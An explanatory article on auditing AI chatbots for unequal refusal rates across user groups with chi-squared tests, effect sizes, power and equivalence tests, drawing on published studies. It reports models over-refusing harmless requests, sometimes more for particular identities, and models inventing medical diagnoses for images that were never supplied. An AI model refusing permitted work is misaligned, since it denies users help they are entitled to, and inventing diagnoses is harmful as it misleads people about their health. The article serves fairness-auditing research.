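# What chi-squared tests of refusal rates can show about unequal treatment of AI users

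## What a refusal-rate audit compares

A refusal-rate audit checks whether an AI system refuses requests from some groups of people more often than from others. The auditor collects requests, records which group each came from and whether the system fulfilled it, and then compares the share of each group's requests that the system refused, under a stated rule for what counts as a refusal. Auditors often finish with a chi-squared test of independence, a standard test for tables of counts, to judge whether the gap between groups is larger than chance alone would readily produce. The same design can be used to compare how often each group received harmful answers.

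An outsider can run such an audit without seeing the system's inner workings. Before calculating anything, the auditor has to decide what counts as a refusal and what counts as a group, and published audits differ on both.

### Where refusals come from

Some refusals are stock sentences such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." Others are harder to spot. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, put sensitive requests to GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. If a user asks how people cheat on tests, for example, they count a reply that urges the user to study hard instead as a refusal, because it doesn't provide what the user asked for. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, add a category for partial refusals, in which the model does the task but adds a disclaimer or an ethical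 objection. An auditor who uses only two categories has to count each partial refusal as either a refusal or a non-refusal.

A refusal in a deployed product can come from the model itself, a separate filter, or a rule attached to the user's account. Models learn to refuse during training, and developers can change the threshold for refusal a lot between versions. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

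The filter, which developers call a safety classifier, is a separate program that can block a request regardless of how the main model would have responded. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* lists the areas in which classifiers can decline requests to the company's Claude models, including cybersecurity and biology, and warns that benign work can also trigger them. Developers can have a different Claude model answer a declined request. The user then gets an answer, possibly from a less capable model, and the auditor has to decide whether to count this as a refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) notes that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals are distinct events, but the system labels both "refusal", so an auditor who counts only that label combines the two.

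Account-level rules change the refusal threshold for particular users. OpenAI refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that it assesses as higher risk. It also uses a model to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from the age of the account, the hours of activity and other signals, and applies the more restricted version when it is unsure, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that the prediction is "not perfect" and explains how a misclassified adult can reverse it with a selfie or an identity document. Users whom the company believes to be minors face stricter limits on sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, among other subjects, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The system's answers therefore depend on a demographic trait by design, and no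 statistical test is needed to establish this.

How the auditor accesses the system determines which of these layers the audit tests. Academic researchers often run an open model on their own machines, without the provider's filters and account rules. Developers' own figures can have the same limit. OpenAI, for example, ran the main safety benchmarks for Astra without its system-level safeguards. If a live product's records show a gap in refusal rates, however, the gap could come from any of the layers, and the auditor cannot tell which from a count of refusals.

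### Right and wrong refusals

A refusal can make a user less likely to continue a conversation. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this effect from two large public collections of chatbot conversations by comparing near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, Kireyev could not distinguish the effect from zero. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements, and the user's intent accounted for almost none.

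When refusals fall more heavily on one group, researchers call this a quality-of-service harm because some people get a worse product than others. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, point out that bias audits often discard refusals before scoring the remaining text, and so miss this harm. When they included the refusals, none of the seven scoring tools they tried could identify the gap between groups, since each tool scores one response at a time. Counting refusals by group addresses this weakness in bias audits.

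A low refusal rate does not by itself show good service, because some requests should be refused. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example in which a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, and the model Llama-3-8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. The opposite mistake is a harmful answer, which auditors measure by the harmful-output rate, the share of responses they label harmful under a stated rule.

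Across 21 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and unsafe answers to toxic prompts (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic ones. Airavata-7B did badly on both measures, refusing 40.70% of harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to 11.70% of toxic ones. An audit that records only refusals will therefore miss users who received unsafe answers.

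The right response often depends on facts that are not in the request. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a holiday show, doing a school project or building explosives. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give as much help as safety allows in such cases. Older training pushed them to either comply or refuse outright. The change may well be better for users, but it makes it harder to classify a response as a refusal or an answer.

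### Three meanings of "group"

In published audits, "group" can refer to the person asking, a signal in a test prompt, or the subject of the prompt.

The user group is the demographic group of the person making the request. Suppose a city runs a chatbot for questions about benefits, asks residents for their ethnicity when they register, and finds that the chatbot refused 6% of requests from Somali residents and 4% from Polish residents. Most people would probably take a headline about unequal refusals to mean this kind of difference, which is hard to observe. One of the two collections Kireyev used has no user identifiers, and in the other Kireyev could tell users apart only by a scrambled internet address, which does not reveal race or gender. Even an operator that records users' demographics may have only a guess, as with ChatGPT's predicted ages.

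An identity cue is anything in the input that signals a user's group, such as a name, a dialect, a stated identity or an earlier conversation. For example, an auditor might send a chatbot the same question about contesting an eviction from two invented users, one named "Mohammed" and the other "Oliver". Li and colleagues did this with self-introductions that ChatGPT had written for invented users, and they stress that these personas are not a representative sample of any real group. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) varied first names in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness toward the person using the chatbot, as opposed to the people whom a system ranks or screens for someone else.

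An audit can also compare the groups that prompts are about. For example, an auditor might ask for a joke about Norwegians and then for the same joke about Nigerians, both times from a blank account, so that the user stays the same. Khorramrouz and Levy filled 800 templates for malicious requests with the names of 41 groups and ran chi-squared tests on the responses. Among nationalities, the models refused requests targeting Mexicans most often, and those targeting Americans, Canadians and the French least often. Refusing a malicious request protects the people it targets, so on this evidence Mexicans are better protected than Americans.

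When the prompts are harmless, a higher refusal rate means the opposite. Kashif and colleagues asked models about everyday situations, such as renting a room to someone or working alongside them, and varied the person's nationality and mental health. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 times when the person was American. *VISTA* (2026) gives refusal rates for six models that answer questions about photographs of people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time when the person pictured was Asian and 35.4% when the person was Black, while four of the other models rarely refused.

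Another type of study fits none of these categories because the researcher assigns the identity to the model, which then answers as a member of some group. These studies do show that a small change in wording can greatly change the refusal rate. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) reports that a version of Google's Gemma model refused 28.73% of the time in the role of a "black person" and 3.00% in the role of an "african-american person".

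Evidence about one kind of group does not carry over to another, and it may not carry over between different cues for the same group. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested two open models with prompts that either stated the user's identity or only hinted at it through dialect. Refusals rose when the prompt stated that the user was Black, but fell almost to zero when the instruction imitated African American Vernacular English. The dialect prompts also drew more negative content on sensitive topics, so the lower refusal rate was not a clear benefit. An audit that used only one type of prompt would have reached the opposite conclusion from an audit that used only the other. Neither type shows how the models treat actual Black users, who rarely state their race before asking a question and do not all write in one dialect.

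Refusal rates for prompts about a group are even weaker evidence of how a model treats users in that group. Mexican users don't usually ask chatbots for insults about Mexicans. A model that reliably refuses to write such insults might serve Mexican users better than other users, worse, or equally well.

### Logs and constructed prompts

Requests come from one of two sources. The first is usage logs, which record what real people asked and what the system replied. They show the product as people use it, with its filters and account rules on. But the auditor doesn't control who asks what, so groups can have different refusal rates just because they ask for different things. Results from one set of users also may not hold for another. Kireyev warns that people in the two public collections tend to be enthusiasts and testers, and found that a refusal by the same version of GPT-4o reduced continued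 use by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic but by 2.9 in a sample weighted toward risky prompts.

Constructed prompts let the auditor use identical wording for every group and repeat each prompt as often as the budget allows. But the prompts are artificial, and sometimes the set of questions is heavily selected. Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused for at least one of 22 trial personas but not for all of them. This is a sensible way to look for differences, since a request that is always or never refused cannot reveal any. It also means that their refusal rates, which ran from 40% to 76% for political requests from liberal and conservative personas, don't show how often ordinary users are refused.

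Some researchers use real conversations in controlled comparisons. Eloundou and colleagues replayed users' opening messages under different user names. They used only the opening messages because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next. The method allows a like-for-like comparison on real questions but, as they acknowledge, it misses differences between groups in topic and writing style. A log contains those differences, but mixed with everything else that distinguishes one user from another.

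### The table and the question

Whatever the source, the auditor ends up with a contingency table, a table of counts with one row per group and one column per outcome. The smallest version looks like this before anyone has counted anything:

| | Refused | Not refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | | | |
| Group B | | | |
| Total | | | |

Each request is counted in one inner cell of the table, and a group's refusal rate is its "refused" count divided by its row total. An audit of harmful answers instead uses the columns "harmful" and "not harmful". A pooled test is a chi-squared test on all the requests together, regardless of what users asked. It compares the counts with those expected if group and outcome were unrelated.

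An auditor who finds a gap might call it discrimination, a word that covers two different complaints. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. An example would be a chatbot that declined a tax question from a user with an Arabic name but would have answered it if the user had another name.

A practice has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification. For example, a filter that blocked every message naming a strong painkiller might have a disparate impact on disabled users.

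What a court would accept as proof of either is a separate question. The table records each request's group and the system's response, but disparate treatment concerns the reason for that response. Can a test on this table show that a system treats users differently because of their group?

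## How the test is computed and what its result says

A chi-squared test of refusal rates starts from the null hypothesis that group and outcome are independent, meaning that requests from group A and group B are equally likely to be refused. The auditor calculates the counts expected under this hypothesis, measures how far the observed counts are from them, and finds how often chance alone would produce a distance at least that large.

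### One table worked in full

Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 requests from each of two groups. The system refused 380 of group A's requests (3.8%) and 740 of group B's (7.4%).

| | Refused | Not refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 380 | 9,620 | 10,000 |
| Group B | 740 | 9,260 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,120 | 18,880 | 20,000 |

The expected count for a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. For refusals in group A, this is 10,000 × 1,120 / 20,000 = 560. Group B has the same row total, so its expected number of refusals is also 560, and each group's expected number of non-refusals is 9,440.

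Every observed count is 180 away from its expected count. The auditor squares each difference, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Each refusal cell contributes 32,400 / 560, or about 57.9, and each non-refusal cell contributes 32,400 / 9,440, or about 3.4. The total is about 122.6. Dividing by the expected count gives the refusal cells more weight, because a difference of 180 is larger relative to 560 than to 9,440.

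To judge whether 122.6 is large, the auditor needs the degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can vary once the totals are fixed. The formula is (rows − 1) × (columns − 1), which gives 1 here because the totals and any one cell determine the other three. With one degree of freedom, a statistic above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis, and 5% is the usual cutoff for calling a result significant.

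The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. For a statistic of 122.6, it is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸, so chance is not a credible explanation of this gap. The p-value is not the probability that the system is fair. Its calculation also assumes that the 20,000 requests are independent, which is often untrue of real logs.

### What a significant result leaves open

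An auditor who rejects the null hypothesis accepts the alternative, which is only that group and outcome are not independent. The alternative does not specify which group is refused more often. If we swapped the two rows of the table, so that group A had the 740 refusals, the statistic would still be 122.6. The alternative also does not specify how much the rates differ, since any departure from equal rates satisfies it. In a table with more than two groups, it does not identify which group differs from the others.

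The result also doesn't show why the refusal rates differ. It would be the same 122.6 if the system treated group B more harshly or if group B asked for more of the things the system refuses to everyone.

Auditors can recover the direction and the location, though not the cause, from the adjusted standardized residuals. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Equal Confusion Fairness*, recommend them as a follow-up because the chi-squared test is "omnibus", meaning that it covers the whole table at once. The residual for a cell is the difference between its observed and expected counts, divided by the standard error of that difference:

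residual = (observed − expected) / √(expected × (1 − row share) × (1 − column share))

Each share is the row's or column's total divided by the grand total. If the null hypothesis is true, a residual roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond about ±2 are unusual. Gursoy and Kakadiaris suggest a stricter cutoff of ±3.29, because a table with many cells is more likely to contain an unusual value by chance.

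In the worked table, the residual for refusals is −11.1 in group A and +11.1 in group B. All four residuals in a two-by-two table have the same absolute size, which is the square root of the chi-squared statistic, so they add only the direction of the difference, which is that group B was refused more often.

Residuals are more useful in larger tables. Gursoy and Kakadiaris analysed 4,020 people in Florida whom COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in US courts, had rated for their risk of violent reoffending. They compared six racial groups across four outcomes: rightly or wrongly rated risky, and rightly or wrongly rated not risky. The overall test was significant, but that result alone doesn't show which groups or outcomes differed from what was expected. The residuals show that far more African-American defendants than expected were in both "risky" columns, with residuals of 9.6 for right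 ratings and 8.5 for wrong ones. White defendants had large negative residuals in both columns. For Asian and Native American defendants, no residual passed the cutoff.

### Significance and size

The chi-squared statistic grows with the number of requests. If we multiplied every count in the worked table by ten, the refusal rates would stay the same and the statistic would rise to about 1,226. Cramér's V removes this effect of sample size:

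V = √(χ² / (N × m))

N is the number of requests, and m is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for complete association. In the worked table, V is √(122.6 / 20,000), or about 0.08.

The next table compares this audit with two others. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap in percentage points, which is the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data.

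| Requests per group | Refusal rates | Statistic | p-value | Cramér's V | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.8% and 7.4% | 122.6 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.08 | 3.0 to 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0% and 3.1% | 16.9 | 0.00004 | 0.003 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 500 | 3% and 5% | 2.6 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.4 to 4.4 |

In the million-request audit, the result is highly significant, but the gap is only one refusal per thousand requests. The gap in the 500-request audit is twenty times as wide but not statistically significant. An auditor who ranked these systems by p-value would be more concerned about the wrong one. The confidence intervals are much more informative. They show that the gap in the million-request audit is real but tiny, while the gap in the 500-request audit could be anywhere from zero to more than four percentage points.

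When refusals are rare, a low Cramér's V in a refusal audit is poor evidence that a gap is trivial. Under the conventional bands that Gursoy and Kakadiaris adapt, an association in a two-by-two table counts as small from about 0.1. The worked table's V is only 0.08, yet the system refused group B almost twice as often as group A. V is this low because it cannot get near 1 with these totals. Even if all 1,120 refusals had fallen on group B, it would be only about 0.24.

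It is better to report the rates themselves, with both their difference and their ratio. In the worked table the ratio is 1.95, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 2.2. The difference is the number of extra refusals group B received per hundred requests, and the ratio measures how unevenly refusals fell on the two groups. Rates of 0.1% and 0.2% have the same ratio as rates of 40% and 80%, but the two gaps would matter to users in very different ways.

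### Power

Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. With 500 requests per group and true refusal rates of 3% and 5%, the power is only about 36%, so an auditor would miss the gap in almost two out of three such audits. The p-value of 0.11 in the 500-request audit is therefore very weak evidence that the two groups are refused at the same rate.

Auditors can calculate how many requests they need before they collect any. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that also allows for a tolerated gap. For refusal rates it becomes:

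N = (z₁ + z₂)² × (a(1 − a)/s + b(1 − b)/(1 − s)) / (true gap − tolerated gap)²

Here a and b are the two refusal rates, and s is the share of requests that come from group A. z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power; at 5% significance and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. With refusal rates of 3% and 5%, equal groups and no tolerated gap, the auditor needs about 1,500 requests per group, three times as many as in the 500-request audit.

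Because the term in the denominator is squared, small gaps require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 3.0% and 3.1%, an audit needs about 464,000 requests per group. To show that a true gap of 2 points exceeds a tolerated gap of 1 point, the auditor needs about 6,000 requests per group, four times the number needed to show that the gap exceeds zero.

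Uneven groups also increase the number of requests needed. Suppose only one request in ten comes from group B, as might happen with a minority in a usage log. The auditor would then need about 10,000 requests in total to detect a difference between refusal rates of 3% and 5%, compared with 3,000 when the groups are equal. Almost all of the extra requests come from group A and add little information. An auditor who can choose whom to sample should collect more requests from the smaller group.

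### Showing that a gap is small

A non-significant result does not show that two groups receive equal treatment, because the test can miss a serious gap when the sample is small. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that significance tests cannot provide positive evidence of fairness. When the sample is very large, the test will also flag a gap that nobody would object to.

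Huang and Hooker recommend an equivalence test, a method that drug regulators have long used to show that two medicines act alike. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap. The test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, and the auditor must find evidence against this. For a 5% significance level, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The system passes if the whole interval is inside the margin and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval crosses the edge of the margin, they call the result "insufficient information" and insist that it is not a pass.

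With a margin of one percentage point, the three audits in the table have different results. The audit in the worked table fails, since its 90% interval runs from 3.1 to 4.1 points. The million-request audit passes, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.14 points, although its chi-squared test was highly significant. The 500-request audit is inconclusive, since its interval runs from just below zero to 4.0 points. Even if both true refusal rates were 4%, an auditor would need about 6,600 requests per group for an 80% chance of passing the one-point test.

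Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, describe an audit in this style that a company ran on its own deployed product, which recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or send the case to a human reviewer. They compared the product's error rates across groups in 7,166 cases that nurses had also reviewed, with a margin of 5 percentage points either way. The intervals fell inside the margin for most characteristics, including sex and age. They did not for race, because few records stated it, and Selvaraj and colleagues report that result as inconclusive. A conventional audit might have reported "no significant difference" for race, which readers could have mistaken for evidence that the error rates were similar.

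The result depends heavily on the margin. A margin of 5 points may suit error rates in insurance reviews, but it is far too wide for refusals that occur in only a few percent of requests. The worked table would pass with that margin, even though group B's refusal rate is nearly double group A's.

A margin on the ratio would catch this. Huang and Hooker require a system to pass on both the difference and the ratio, and they use the common benchmark of 0.80 for the ratio, which allows values from 0.80 to 1.25. The ratio of refusal rates in the worked table is 1.95, far outside that range. But an auditor who used the rates of fulfilled requests would get 92.6% / 96.2%, or 0.96, and the system would pass easily, even though the chi-squared statistic is the same either way. The auditor should therefore choose which outcome the ratio refers to before seeing the data, and state that choice.

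An equivalence test requires the company to prove that its system is within the margin. An outside auditor making an accusation should instead have to prove that the system is outside it. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) takes as its null hypothesis that the gap is tolerable, and certifies a violation only if the lower confidence bound for the gap exceeds the tolerance. In the worked table, the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 3.1 points, so this rule would certify a violation if the tolerance were 3 points but not if it were 3.5.

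Tang and colleagues also offer more sensitive tests for early warning, which miss fewer real violations but raise more false alarms. Whether to use one depends on what follows an alarm, because a false alarm does much less harm if it leads a developer to look at some logs than if it leads to a fine or a public accusation.

### Small counts and small groups

The p-value of a chi-squared test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are small. A common rule, which Gursoy and Kakadiaris take from the statistician William Cochran, requires expected counts of at least 5 in at least 80% of the cells and at least 1 in every cell. The rule applies to expected counts, so a cell with no observed refusals does not by itself violate it.

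The rule is easy to break unintentionally. Gursoy and Kakadiaris' table of COMPAS ratings by race breaks both parts of it. The table includes only seven Native American defendants, which gives expected counts of about 0.5 and 0.6 in two cells. In total, 7 of its 24 expected counts are below 5. Their overall conclusion is probably safe, since the largest residuals come from the largest groups, but the approximation is unreliable for the smallest one.

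For two-by-two tables with small counts, auditors can use Fisher's exact test, which does not need the chi-squared approximation. The auditor lists every possible table with the same row and column totals as the observed one and calculates the probability of each under the null hypothesis. The p-value is the combined probability of all the tables that are no more likely than the observed one.

Suppose a system refused 1 of 20 requests from one group and 6 of 20 from another. The expected number of refusals is 3.5 in each group. The chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.04, and Fisher's test gives about 0.09. The chi-squared test is the wrong one here, and an auditor who used it would report a significant gap on weak evidence. But Fisher's test tends to be conservative in very small samples and will miss some real gaps.

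Small counts are hard to avoid when an audit examines intersectional groups (those that combine several characteristics, such as older Black women). Two sexes, six ethnic groups and five age bands make 60 groups. At a refusal rate of 4%, each group needs 125 requests before its expected number of refusals reaches 5, and the rarest groups may never have that many requests.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose choosing the test by group size. They compare each group with everyone else. If all four counts in the comparison are at least 30, they use a Wald test, which, like the chi-squared test, relies on a large-sample approximation. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which starts from a prior that favours no particular rates, updates it with the observed counts, and simulates many pairs of refusal rates from the updated distribution.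 They reject the null hypothesis if the middle 95% of the simulated gaps does not include zero. The 500-request audit would use the Bayesian test because group A had only 15 refusals. The resulting interval is roughly −0.5 to 4.5 points, close to the ordinary one.

The Bayesian test gives a usable interval for any sample size, but Ferrara and colleagues describe a "no-power" zone in which a group is too small for any result to count as evidence of a disparity. If a system gives an unfavourable decision to 90% of people, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions, before the test can show that it is worse off. If the unfavourable rate is 30%, 6 unfavourable decisions in a group of 10 are enough.

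Most refusal audits are at the low end of this scale, where a small sample can show that a system refuses a group very often but can hardly ever show that it refuses one unusually rarely. If the overall refusal rate is 4%, the probability of three refusals in ten requests is about 0.6%. A group with no refusals would need about 74 requests before its record looked unusual at the 5% level.

### Many tests and repeated tests

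At a 5% significance level, a test raises a false alarm in about one in 20 cases where no gap exists. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a system with no gaps has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of groups. Khorramrouz and Levy used 41 groups. Comparing every pair of them would take 820 tests and produce about 41 false alarms if no group differed from any other.

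The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 820 comparisons, the cutoff would fall from 0.05 to about 0.00006. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it greatly reduces the power to detect real differences, particularly for small groups.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a cutoff that rises with its rank, so that on average at most about 5% of the flagged groups should be false alarms. Tang and colleagues combine this procedure with their tolerance test to check many groups at once for gaps that exceed the tolerance. Their guarantee covers only groups that do not overlap, so it would not apply to an audit that tested women, Black users and Black women together.

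Either correction works only if the auditor counts every test they ran. If an auditor tries eight ways of grouping users and reports only the one with a significant result, without correcting for the others, the p-value has no clear meaning. Huang and Hooker therefore want auditors to settle all their choices, including the margins, before they examine the data.

Repeatedly testing live logs creates a similar problem. A company might rerun the test every week as new requests arrive and raise an alarm the first time the p-value drops below 0.05. Each test is another chance for a false alarm. With ten equally spaced tests of the accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps rising with more tests. Ordinary p-values are valid only when the auditor decides in advance when to stop.

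*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a test for auditors who query a system one request at a time. After each response, the auditor divides how well the data fit the best explanation in which the gap exceeds the tolerance by how well they fit the best explanation in which it does not. The auditor stops and declares a violation if this ratio rises above an upper limit, or compliance if it falls below a lower limit. Otherwise the audit continues until the query budget runs out.

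This can save many queries when a system's gap is clearly above or below the tolerance, but Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that audits often ended without a conclusion when the gap was near it. They present their stopping limits as working thresholds that don't guarantee exact error rates, so a company that needs a firm limit on false alarms would have to check the thresholds by simulation first. The developer of a live product may also update the model during the audit. An audit that combines data from before and after an update measures an average of two systems, and users may no longer be using either one.

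### A strong association from one condition

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) used the chi-squared test on a case in which refusal is the right response. Vohra asked three models to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a skin mole. The prompt said an image was attached, but there was none, so any diagnosis was made up.

Each prompt ran 100 times without any description of the user and 100 times with each of 12 self-descriptions, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man." The descriptions combined two ages, two sexes and three racial labels (white, Black and brown). For each model and type of image, the 1,300 responses formed a table with 13 rows and two columns. Vohra applied a Bonferroni correction for nine tests and found a significant association in six. One of the other three could not be tested because Claude Opus 4.7 refused every MRI request. Vohra also reports Cramér's V, since 1,300 responses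 can make even a modest association highly significant.

The largest value, 0.92, was for Claude and skin moles, and it came almost entirely from one description of the user. Claude named a disease in 94 of 100 responses to the 65-year-old white man, 5 to the white woman of the same age, 3 to the 32-year-old white man and 1 to the 65-year-old brown man. It refused every request in the other nine conditions, including the one with no description. A reader who saw only the 0.92 might conclude that Claude's refusals depended almost entirely on who the user claimed to be.

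The statistic recalculated from these counts is about 1,104, which reproduces the V of 0.92. The 65-year-old white man's row accounts for about 92% of the statistic, and without that row V drops to about 0.18. Even this lower figure is not very reliable, because the expected number of made-up diagnoses per condition is then only 0.75, too low for the chi-squared approximation. Nearly all of the made-up diagnoses went to older white men, which may surprise readers who assume that a large demographic effect means worse treatment of a minority.

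Claude's result also depended on one word. When Vohra repeated the 65-year-old white man's prompt with "skin lesion" in place of "skin mole", Claude refused all 100 times. Vohra made the same change in the condition where GPT-5.4's answers had shifted most, and GPT-5.4 named the same disease 65% of the time, compared with 62% before. So Claude's V of 0.92 accurately describes its responses to one set of prompts, but it is a poor guide to how Claude answers questions about skin in general.

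GPT-5.4's result for skin moles was a V of 0.21. The model made up a diagnosis about half the time for each of the three racial labels, but only 19% of the time when the user gave no description. A large part of the association therefore reflects the difference between stating an identity and stating none. To test for unequal treatment of racial groups, an auditor should leave out the no-description row or run a separate test for it.

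This doesn't explain why Claude singled out older white men. Vohra points out that melanoma, the disease it named, is more common among them, so the model may have learned a true fact about prevalence, a bias in its training data, or both. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Whatever the cause, making a diagnosis without an image is a mistake.

### Four associations from the same refusals

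Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, came across refusals while studying something else. They asked six models to fill in a questionnaire about abortion stigma in the role of 627 invented women, each with an age, race, education, religion and reproductive history. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that refused outright. Sharma and colleagues tested its refusals against four of the women's characteristics:

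| Characteristic | Highest refusal rate | Lowest refusal rate | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 61.2% (less than high school) | 4.2% (some college) | 0.46 |
| Race | 75.0% ("Other") | 8.1% (white) | 0.42 |
| Religiosity | 42.6% (very religious) | 7.8% (somewhat religious) | 0.37 |
| Age | 60.0% (15 to 18) | 6.6% (19 to 24) | 0.36 |

All four p-values are below 0.001, and the statistics can be reproduced from the published counts. Some groups are small, but all are large enough for the test to be valid for the table as a whole. The smallest group has 32 Asian or Pacific Islander personas, with about 5.5 expected refusals. The model refused 8 of them (25%), and the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 13% to 42%, so this group's rate is very uncertain.

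As in Vohra's study, one category accounts for most of the racial association. The 40 personas labeled "Other" contribute about 85% of the chi-squared statistic. Without them, the remaining groups still differ significantly, but V falls from 0.42 to about 0.15. "Other" is also hard to interpret because it is a leftover category rather than an actual group.

Each test sorts the same 107 refusals by a different characteristic, so the four associations are not separate findings. The characteristics also overlap. Sharma and colleagues allowed at most 7 of the 35 teenage personas to have any college education, so at least 28 of them were in the two least educated groups, where refusals were most common. A high refusal rate for teenagers would by itself raise the rate for less educated personas, and vice versa. The stated reason for some refusals was the involvement of a minor, which suggests that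 age had a separate effect.

The figure of 107 also depends on a counting rule. Sharma and colleagues ran each persona three times and counted it as refused if the model refused at least once. The model refused 52 to 64 personas in any single run, and 17 in all three. Counting only those refused in all three runs would also be defensible, but the expected count for the smallest racial group would then have been below 1, making the chi-squared test unreliable.

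Llama-3.1-8B was playing the role of these women, so the associations don't show how often it would refuse a real woman who asked for help after an abortion.

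## Errors in the labels and dependence between records

A chi-squared test assumes that every count is correct and every request is independent. Audits rarely meet either condition. A judge may mistake an answer for a refusal, a tool that guesses ethnicity may put a user in the wrong group, and one user may send fifty of the requests. Some of these problems hide a real gap, and others produce a highly significant gap between groups that the system treated alike.

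### Keyword rules, judges and human readers

The cheapest way to label refusals is a keyword rule, which counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry". Another option is an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's responses according to written instructions. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing deployed chatbots, notes that an LLM judge handles context better than a fixed list of phrases. Auditors usually check either method against human labels for a small sample.

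Keyword rules go out of date as models change their wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and studied how they refused. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. A rule that searched for "sorry" would find most of the older models' refusals and almost none of the newer ones'. Suppose one group of users mostly has a free product that runs an older model, while another pays for the latest one. The rule would then show a gap even if both groups were refused equally often.

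Some refusals contain no phrase that marks them as refusals. In about 10% of the refusals that Li, Wang and colleagues collected, the reader had to infer that the model was declining. The model offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and supplied other, safer content in 39%. A keyword rule may miss a response that goes straight to the safer content, and a judge with loose instructions may count it as an answer. Li, Wang and colleagues ask only whether the response delivered what the user requested, regardless of what the model said it would do.

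Partial refusals also affect the count. In the same study, 77% of responses did not do what the user asked, 4% did part of it, 17% did all of it, and a safety filter blocked the remaining 2%. So the refusal rate is between 77% and 83%, depending on how the auditor counts partial answers and filter blocks. That range is wider than the 3.6-point gap in the worked table. The counting rule matters most when a system tends to refuse one group outright and partly answer the other. An auditor should therefore run the comparison under each defensible rule and report all the results.

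Human labels are the usual standard, but people disagree about borderline cases. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares labels for responses to XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts in which some harmless requests sound dangerous. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of responses. Where the annotators agreed, keyword matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard, a classifier trained for this kind of task, did so 96.3% of the time. These figures overstate the accuracy of both methods because they exclude the disputed responses, which were mostly partial answers.

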